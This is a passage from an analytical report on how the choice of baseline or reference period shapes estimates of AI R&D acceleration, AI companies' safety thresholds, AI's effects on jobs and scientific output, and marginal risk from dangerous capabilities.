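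Points can also be converted into time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Ten points would then quadruple that length, for example from one hour to four. But Naam also looks at records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes long at Google. He estimates that the lengths predicted from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A doubled growth rate on the index therefore doesn't show that AI's usefulness at work is growing twice as fast.

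A short reference period makes the baseline rate of progress noisier. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models without step-by-step reasoning, the best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 134.3 in October 2024 and 135.8 in February 2025. It rose at 12.6 points a year over the first four months and 5.2 points a year over the next three and a half. An analyst who used the second period as the reference would report an acceleration 2.4 times as large as one who used the first. The plausible range for the October score is almost nine points wide, so the apparent slowdown could easily be measurement error.

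### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study of the pace of AI R&D at a company. METR staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews.

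Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

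The main figure that remained public comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. hugobowne's *Epoch AI* explains that this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. On Anthropic's version, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

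Based on all its evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain.

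A month or two earlier, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration lower, at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October 2026. They extended the recent period, so they mainly raised the current growth rate, not the rate it was compared with. Mowshowitz writes that these models rule out an argument one could make without them, that the model Claude Mythos was a single jump and progress had otherwise continued at its old pace.

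Adding unreleased models can also make progress falsely appear to accelerate if analysts date them differently from older ones. Suppose a company releases a model every 12 months, three months after training ends, and each scores 15 points higher than the last. If an analyst dates the latest released model by its release and the unreleased one by the end of its training, the gap shrinks to nine months. Growth then appears to be 20 points a year instead of 15.

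### Whether earlier growth was unusually slow

METR warned that it may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to reasons why Anthropic's growth during the reference period, 2023 to 2025, was unusually low. The warning appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's report.

Anthropic may have been catching up. Suppose the best models in the industry gain 15 points a year and one company is 10 points behind. If it catches up within a year, it gains 25 points, 1.67 times the industry's gain, even though the industry hasn't sped up. Naam thinks catching up explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, although their analysis leaves open how much came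 from AI.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of with its own earlier ones. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR offered two possible explanations, that Anthropic might have been catching up or that it might have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. Catching up should add less and less to a company's progress once it reaches the front, so a few more years of data would help distinguish it from a lasting acceleration.

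A total can also start growing faster when none of its parts do. Todd (2026) gives the example of AI company revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, growth in leading AI companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Someone who saw only the total could wrongly conclude that each company's growth had sped up.

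The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the other side of METR's ratio. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and Ord argues that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for one, he finds that the scores support an acceleration of only about 1.4. In general, if growth continues at g points a year but a single jump adds J points during a period of T years, then:

apparent acceleration = 1 + J ÷ (g × T)

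If g is 15 points a year, a jump of 9 points makes growth look 1.6 times as fast as before when measured over one year, but only 1.2 times as fast over three. Ord's point is compatible with METR's finding about compute, since a company's total compute can grow at its usual pace while a single model gets an unusually large share. One year of scores after October 2025 isn't enough to clearly distinguish a large jump from a steeper trend.

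METR still concluded that progress had accelerated, for several reasons. It repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different sets of tests and some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure of around two. Interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling, though METR found them hard to interpret. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously, and that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, looked for a flaw using public data and was convinced.

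There were also reasons to think the estimate was too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and Anthropic's index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, growth in scores hadn't sped up much even as AI solved problems that had been open for decades.

Slow earlier growth could explain all of the 1.9 figure only if the normal rate were almost twice the one METR measured, which seems unlikely. A normal rate 46% higher than METR's would bring the figure down to 1.3, the low end of METR's range. That is plausible, particularly if a one-off jump explains part of the increase. The public evidence therefore supports an acceleration more strongly than it supports a doubling. For the doubling, outsiders have to rely on METR's reading of redacted data.

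### How the fitting window changes the trend

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested for acceleration without choosing a single reference period in advance. It took four measures of capability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated this. A curve that matches past data only because it is flexible tends to predict poorly.

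Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On these, two straight lines fitted the data from 2023 onwards best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend about two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, built from WeirdML, a single line fitted best, though Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

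An estimate that compares today with 2023 includes the switch to reasoning models. METR's reference period already includes part of that switch, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The 1.9 figure is therefore less likely to merely repeat Epoch AI's finding, although a reference period that mixes slow and fast months is hard to interpret.

Time horizons have the same problem. They are based on human completion times, but analysts usually describe their growth with a doubling time. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR's first study found a doubling every seven months since 2019, and cites *Nature* for a doubling every three months in 2024. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026).

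Comparing pairs of models gives doubling times for other periods. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months. Claude Opus 4.6 also had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
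|---|---|---|
| From 2019, as of March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 only | 3 months | 16-fold |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 64-fold |
| METR's estimate in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Dividing an old doubling time by a new one gives the relative speed of progress. The November 2026 rate is 1.9 times as fast as the trend since 2019 (7 ÷ 3.6) but 17% slower than the 2024 rate (3 ÷ 3.6), so "progress has nearly doubled" and "progress has slowed" both correctly describe it. The comparison is rough, because METR revised its task set in between and a single year contains few record-setting models. The two-month figure is even less reliable, because it depends on two estimates with large margins of error.

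Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point on it. If they do, the choice of reference period matters more. In November 2026 the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours. They would need 2.6 more doublings to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. They would get there in spring 2028 at the 2019 trend, or in about September 2027 at the November 2026 rate. In March 2025, METR had forecast that this would happen between late 2028 and early 2031.

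### Safety thresholds based on past progress

AI companies use reference periods in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In a 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic measured this progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

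In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to the rate of AI progress, not its researchers' productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. If the relationship follows a power law, staff would have to work about 5.6 times as fast to double the rate of progress.

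Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez notes that METR's analysis of the company's private numbers gave a factor of 1.97. That is below two, but by far less than the margin of error. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR (2026) had raised a related objection, that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

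On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

METR's 1.9 isn't a direct test of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because it compares recent growth with growth before October 2025 rather than with growth in 2018–2024. If progress was slower in those earlier years, the current rate would be a larger multiple of the earlier rate, which could put Anthropic over the threshold. The threshold also covers only acceleration caused by AI, and correcting for that could put Anthropic back under it. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, for example, AI alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.7.

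Time horizons show how much the first correction could matter. If they normally doubled every seven months, progress at twice that rate would double them every 3.5 months. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months is slightly slower than that, but the figure was already down to three months in 2024, when AI did far less of the research. Anthropic doesn't define its threshold by time horizons, and a trend fitted from 2019 to early 2025 covers slightly different years. Still, progress can cross a threshold based on a long, slow period for reasons that have little to do with AI automating research.

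OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used a more recent reference period, 2024, to describe two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One way to reach the upper level, "Critical", is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gave the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and about four weeks as the shortened time. In August 2026 the company announced that it would rewrite its safety rules.

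OpenAI's upper threshold is progress five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's is twice the long-run trend. Because 2024 was a fast year, OpenAI's threshold is more than five times the long-run trend. On time horizons, it would mean a doubling every 18 days, compared with every 3.5 months for Anthropic's. OpenAI's threshold would then require progress almost six times as fast as Anthropic's, rather than the 2.5 times you get by dividing five by two. The two thresholds also serve different purposes, since OpenAI's is meant to detect something close to full automation of AI research.

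### What a frozen reference period secures and loses

With a frozen reference period, the threshold stays fixed as progress speeds up. If a company instead compared each year only with the year before, its rate of progress could rise by 30% every year and never count as doubled, even though after three years it would be 2.2 times the original rate. A frozen period also prevents a company from switching its baseline to a faster recent year as it nears its threshold.

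Older reference periods are harder to measure. GPT-2, released in 2019, solved none of METR's tasks that take people more than a minute, so analysts can't use difficult modern tests to measure how quickly models were improving then. They have to connect the old models to new ones through a chain of intermediate tests, and errors can build up. OpenAI's 2024 baseline is recent, but it still requires researchers to judge how they would work now with the tools of 2024.

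A long average can also hide a trend within the reference period. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output is the increase from the 2021–2024 average to the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR based his estimate of research uplift on this figure, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that daily output was 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3 units in those four years, an average of 1.5. Eight times the average is 12 units, only 5.2 times the 2024 output. Publishing the yearly figures alongside the average would let readers make either comparison.

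Safety teams also need to know the current rate in ordinary units of time, whether or not the threshold has been met. If a new security system takes six months to install and models are improving twice as fast as before, they will improve as much during the installation as they used to in a year.

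## Old data and unusual periods in estimates of economic effects

Economists estimate AI's effects on output and jobs mainly by forecasting them from lists of tasks that AI could do or by looking for them in employment records. The forecasts can be wrong because they rely on outdated AI models, and the measured effects because they are calculated from an unusual starting month.

### Forecasts built on old capability data

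Most task-based forecasts start with O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. The government updates it a batch of occupations at a time, so some descriptions are years older than the edition they appear in. In March 2023, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock used it in *GPTs are GPTs* to estimate how much work language models could affect. They counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality, and had people and GPT-4 judge which tasks qualified. By their estimate, about 80% of US workers had jobs with at least a tenth of the tasks exposed, and about 19% had jobs with at least half exposed.

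Those judgements were about the models of early 2023. The raters' instructions described a model that could read about 2,000 words at a time and didn't know about recent events. Tasks that needed longer documents or current facts, both of which ordinary chatbots now handle, counted only half in the main measure because somebody would first have to build extra software.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used these ratings in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to forecast the effect on total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. In simplified form, his calculation was:

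gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66% over ten years. The 19.9% came from the 2023 ratings. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models. It found that automation would pay for itself in only that share of the work. The 27% averaged the results of two early studies. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40% in early 2023. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support agents resolved 14% more problems per hour with a tool built on GPT-3, which their company introduced in 2020 and 2021.

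Errors in the inputs compound because the inputs are multiplied together. If the first three inputs should each be 1.5 times as high, the total should be 3.4 times as high. The time saving can become outdated especially fast. In METR's developer trials, the direction of the estimate changed within a year.

In November 2025 Anthropic made a similar calculation with newer data in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without AI, and found a typical time saving of about 80%. Anthropic calculated that US labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster if the whole economy adopted such models within ten years. With labour's share at 0.6, that is about 1.1 points a year on Acemoglu's measure, or roughly 11% over the decade, about 16 times Acemoglu's total.

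Better models explain only part of the difference. In Acemoglu's formula, replacing a saving of 27% with one of 80% would triple the total. Assuming people use AI for every exposed task, instead of 23% of them, would more than quadruple it. Anthropic's estimate also has no control group and leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work. In January 2026 the company allowed for tasks that Claude gets wrong, which lowered its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year.

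Other forecasts have barely moved. AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports a March 2026 estimate by Goldman Sachs that AI could automate a quarter of US working hours. In 2023 the bank estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of US work tasks. Models improved enormously between the two estimates, so the unchanged figure is hard to interpret without knowing which models the bank's economists had in mind. AP also reports a Boston Consulting Group forecast that up to 25 million US jobs could disappear within five years. That forecast can't be compared directly with Goldman's estimates, because a task that AI could do isn't necessarily worth automating, and automating it doesn't necessarily eliminate a job.

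### Why late 2022 is an awkward starting point

Studies that use employment records don't have to guess what AI can do, but they do have to choose a starting month. November 2022 is the obvious choice because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, but other factors were also affecting office jobs at the time. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make expansion more expensive, so companies hire less. Many white-collar employers were also correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic, as Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes.

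All of this affected many of the occupations most exposed to AI. If employment in them fell after November 2022, the cause could be AI, interest rates, the end of the hiring boom or some mixture of these.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent study of these effects is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). The November 2025 version reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers had stayed stable.

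Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the study to June 2026. Their records come from the payroll company ADP and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using the 2023 GPT-4 ratings. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. The new headline figure is how far the exposed jobs are below where they would be if they had kept pace:

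shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The raw shortfall grew by 4 points, from 15% in July 2025 to the new figure of 19%. The first version of the study, in August 2025, had a headline figure of 13%, but that figure, like the 16%, came from a statistical model that adjusts for shocks to individual firms. Comparing the 13% with the raw 19% would wrongly suggest that the shortfall had grown by 6 points in under a year.

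The old exposure ratings seem to matter less here than in forecasts, because the study uses them only to rank occupations. A rating that understates what AI can do in every job can still rank the jobs correctly. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used five other measures of exposure, employment of young workers in the most exposed group still fell by 10% to 13%. They also used records of what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell by 9.8% for each standard deviation of automation in the March 2025 records, and by 8.4% in later releases. A new set of ratings would matter more if AI had started to affect jobs in the comparison group, because the two groups would then look more alike and the study would understate the effect.

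Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, how often people do it from home, and how many of its workers have degrees.

| Controls | Change in young workers' employment, most v. least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 points |
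| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the gap is no longer statistically significant. Whether to control for education depends on why it matters. If the pandemic damaged the skills of recent graduates, the control rightly removes an effect that has nothing to do with AI. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn from books, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it removes some of AI's effect. The data can't easily distinguish these explanations, because no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth are graduates.

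### The objection to the base period

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Among software engineers and customer-service workers, nearly half of the decline reported in the 2025 study had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released its version of ChatGPT for companies that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months.

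Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can appear to target young workers. If an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year, employment in the 22-to-25 age band falls from 400 to 300, or 25%, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older age bands stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. In real job postings, they found that junior and senior vacancies had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, which is what a general freeze would produce.

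Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern in claims for unemployment benefits. The risk of claiming began to rise in exposed occupations in early 2022 and stabilised after ChatGPT came out. Exposure to AI appears to have a large effect after the launch in a model that leaves out interest rates, but that effect disappears when the model includes a separate effect of interest rates on exposed occupations.

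Early 2022 is also an unusual starting point. Frank and colleagues note that unemployment risk was then at a low after its pandemic peak and later returned to roughly pre-pandemic levels, so some of the rise was a return to normal. Benefit claims also miss people who never got a first job, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the decline in young workers' employment comes from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving.

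Frank and colleagues analysed more than ten million LinkedIn profiles so that they could include new graduates. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before ChatGPT was released. This is better evidence for an earlier cause, although the job start dates only run to December 2024.

### What the later data show

In their February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted that interest rates affect overall employment but not that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their August update supports this with the sensitivity control in the table above, which changed the gap by only 0.1 points. However, that control uses estimates from interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases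 affected office work.

The update's data from before the pandemic are a more direct answer to the objection about the base period. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose sharply relative to the least exposed jobs in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and was back to about its 2018–19 level by November 2022. The size of the later fall depends on where the count starts:

| Starting point | Relative fall by mid-2026 |
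|---|---|
| 2018–19 average | about 17 points |
| Mid-2020 peak | about 30 points |
| November 2022 | about 18 points |

Counting from the peak would nearly double the fall, to 30 points, but 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic boom. Measuring from November 2022 or from 2018–19 gives almost the same fall. By this measure, late 2022 wasn't an unusually high starting point, and the end of the boom can't by itself explain why exposed jobs are now so far below their earlier position.

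The ageing argument has also weakened over time. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 was older than 25 by June 2026. If employers had frozen hiring only for a year in 2022, the gap would have moved into older age groups by now. Instead, it kept growing among the youngest workers, even after interest rates stabilised and then began to fall, so employers must have continued to hire fewer young people for exposed jobs.

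AI isn't the only possible reason for weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to it. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a job market in which companies hire and fire little, which is hardest on people looking for a first job. That explains weak hiring of young people in general better than it explains the difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Remote work may explain some of that difference. Controlling for it removes much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring in data from online professional profiles and job postings, but the link survived when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on the payroll data.

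The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. ADP's customers include too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey, but the 19% figure is a safer estimate for young office workers at large firms than for young Americans in general.

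Comparisons within firms have also become less clear. In August 2025, young workers' employment in the most exposed group was about 11% lower after adjusting for shocks to each firm. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis with improved occupation codes and newer data, the estimate fell to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed group was about 12% and still significant.

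### The 1.5 million missing jobs

A November 2026 estimate for white-collar workers of all ages uses a much longer reference period, 2005–19. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its trend from those years. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with a projected 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). According to the report, the people affected were mostly never hired, rather than losing jobs they had. Its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of the shortfall.

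Fewer than half of the missing jobs ever existed. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which puts it at roughly 32.6 million in that month. The shortfall therefore has two parts:

33.4 − 31.9 = (33.4 − 32.6) + (32.6 − 31.9) = 0.8 + 0.7 million

The 0.7 million is a fall in actual employment, while the 0.8 million is the gap between the April 2023 level and where the old trend would be today.

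Attributing the whole 1.5 million to AI assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The trend line now extends about seven years beyond the data behind it, so if normal annual growth had been a tenth of a percentage point lower after 2019, the shortfall would shrink by about 230,000 jobs. Growth about two thirds of a point lower would eliminate it. Growth could slow for reasons other than AI, such as an ageing population.

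Pandemic overhiring is a better explanation for the 0.7 million than for the full 1.5 million. If companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then corrected the mistake, employment should fall back to its old path. For employment to fall well below that path, companies would have to overcorrect, or something else would have to reduce their demand for workers.

Fitting the trend from other starting dates would help test the estimate. A trend fitted to 2010–19 would leave out the 2008 financial crisis, and one fitted to 2015–19 would reflect growth just before the pandemic. If the shortfall ranged from half a million to two million across these versions, 1.5 million would be only one of many plausible figures. Researchers could also fit the trend to 2005–14 and check how well it predicts 2019. If it misses by a million jobs in a period without a pandemic or generative AI, a shortfall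 of 1.5 million in 2026 would be much less remarkable.

The month in which employment first fell below the path also matters, because a shortfall that began in 2020 can't be due to ChatGPT. As a simple precaution, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports changes in each sector's employment from both 2019 and 2023.

It would also help to compare white-collar jobs with the rest of the economy, which has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023. The weakness is therefore not universal, but those other jobs may also be below their own 2005–19 path. If they are, slower growth in the whole workforce probably explains some of the white-collar shortfall.

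The report also says that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. That average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which could make the recent share look unusually low if junior jobs made up more of the postings than normal in those years. It also includes the recent year itself, which makes the fall look smaller. Comparing the recent year with 2015–19 would avoid both problems.

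The payroll study and the missing-jobs estimate are both compatible with a modest shortfall in employment against a growing baseline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses in the ADP payroll data. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, below the panel's 6% average. The panel includes only firms that survived the whole period, which tend to grow faster than average, and the study's most exposed group covers different jobs from those in the missing-jobs estimate.

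### When the first detected paper sets the date

All the employment studies above measure changes from the same month for everyone. A researcher can instead measure from the date each person began to use AI. That would avoid the problems of late 2022, but few people record the date, so researchers have to infer it, and their method can show an effect where none exists.

In 2025 Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* that scientists post more preprints (papers released before peer review) after they adopt language models. They used software that detects AI-assisted writing, and counted scientists as adopters from the first month it flagged one of their abstracts. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that this rule makes output appear to rise even if AI has no effect.

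Suppose the software flags each paper with probability 0.3, regardless of who wrote it or how. A month with one paper then has a 30% chance of a detection, and a month with three papers has a 66% chance, so the first detection is likely to fall in a busy month. The months before it have the opposite bias. By definition they contain no flagged papers, and months without flagged papers tend to have few papers. Months after the first detection have no such restriction, so output returns to its normal average.

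For a scientist who averages one paper a month, with random variation (a Poisson distribution) and no change in productivity, the expected numbers are:

| Month | Expected papers |
|---|---|
| Just before the first detection | 0.70 |
| First detection | 1.86 |
| Any later month | 1.00 |

The study compares later months with the month just before adoption, which gives:

apparent gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p) − 1 = 1 ÷ 0.7 − 1 ≈ 43%

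This resembles regression to the mean after a bad month, but the bad month is selected because of how adoption is defined, not because anyone chose to act on it. The apparent gain also doesn't depend on how productive the scientist is. A perfect detector wouldn't remove it, because if 30% of papers really involve AI and the software finds exactly those, p is still 0.3.

Renault and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, with 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed. Across 1,000 simulations, dating adoption by the first detection produced a statistically significant gain in 99.8% of the tests. When they assigned the dates at random, that fell to 4.9%, about what chance would produce. The original study's published chart left out the month of adoption. When Renault and colleagues restored it using the study's own code, output jumped in that month, as expected under this dating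 rule.

They then rebuilt the analysis with real papers and replaced the detector with rules that contain no information about AI use. They also ran the detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed.

| What set the adoption date | Apparent gain in later months |
|---|---|
| AI detector, as in the original study | about 43% |
| An abstract with the word "data", "paper" or "find" | about 45% |
| Random flags | about 35% |
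| AI detector, January 2020 to June 2022 | about 12% |

A scientist's first use of the word "data" after December 2022 therefore appears to increase output as much as adopting a language model does. The smaller gain in the earlier period fits the formula, because the detector flagged fewer papers then.

Language models may still affect scientists' output despite these results. Renault and colleagues don't try to separate the real effect from the false one, and subtracting the 35% from the 43% wouldn't separate them, because the false gain depends on how often each rule flags a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues had already acknowledged that scientists may adopt AI when they are unusually productive, but the dating rule would create a false gain even if scientists adopted AI at random.

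To avoid this bias, researchers need an adoption date that doesn't depend on output, such as the month when a university gave all its staff access to a model. The same bias can arise in studies of companies. If an economist dates a firm's adoption of AI by its first job advert that mentions the technology, the firm is more likely to be counted as an adopter in a month when it posts many adverts. The months before will tend to have fewer adverts than normal, so AI will appear to have increased hiring.

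## Baselines in decisions about dangerous capabilities

An AI company that chooses a poor baseline for a safety evaluation may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, or spend months on unnecessary ones. These safeguards include filters that block help with weapons, monitoring of users, and security against theft of the model.

Companies often make the decision by estimating marginal risk, or how much a model adds to the risk in the baseline. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI, defines risk as the expected harm over a stated period, which gives:

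risk = sum over all outcomes of (probability × harm)

Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If a new model raises that chance to 1.2%, expected annual deaths go from 100 to 120, so the marginal risk is 20 deaths a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

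Marginal risk is popular partly because it is easier to measure than total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence about their absolute probability. Evaluators can still test whether novices get further with a model than without it, even if nobody knows how many novices want to build a weapon.

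### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

How much a new model appears to help novices depends on whether novices without it have only pre-AI tools or can also use existing models. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant. The paper's post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk.

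Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 5% of the time with pre-AI tools, 15% with the best existing model and 17% with a new one. The new model's gain of 12 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline describes the effect of AI as a whole, while its gain of 2 points over the post-AI baseline describes the effect of this release alone.

Some dangers have no pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, largely from historical rates of similar events, and then estimates how much the models add. According to the paper, this method applies differently to losing control of an AI system, because there is no baseline for that. Because such a danger did not exist before AI, its marginal risk over the pre-AI level is its total risk, but a post-AI baseline can still make the marginal risk look small.

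### How small increases add up

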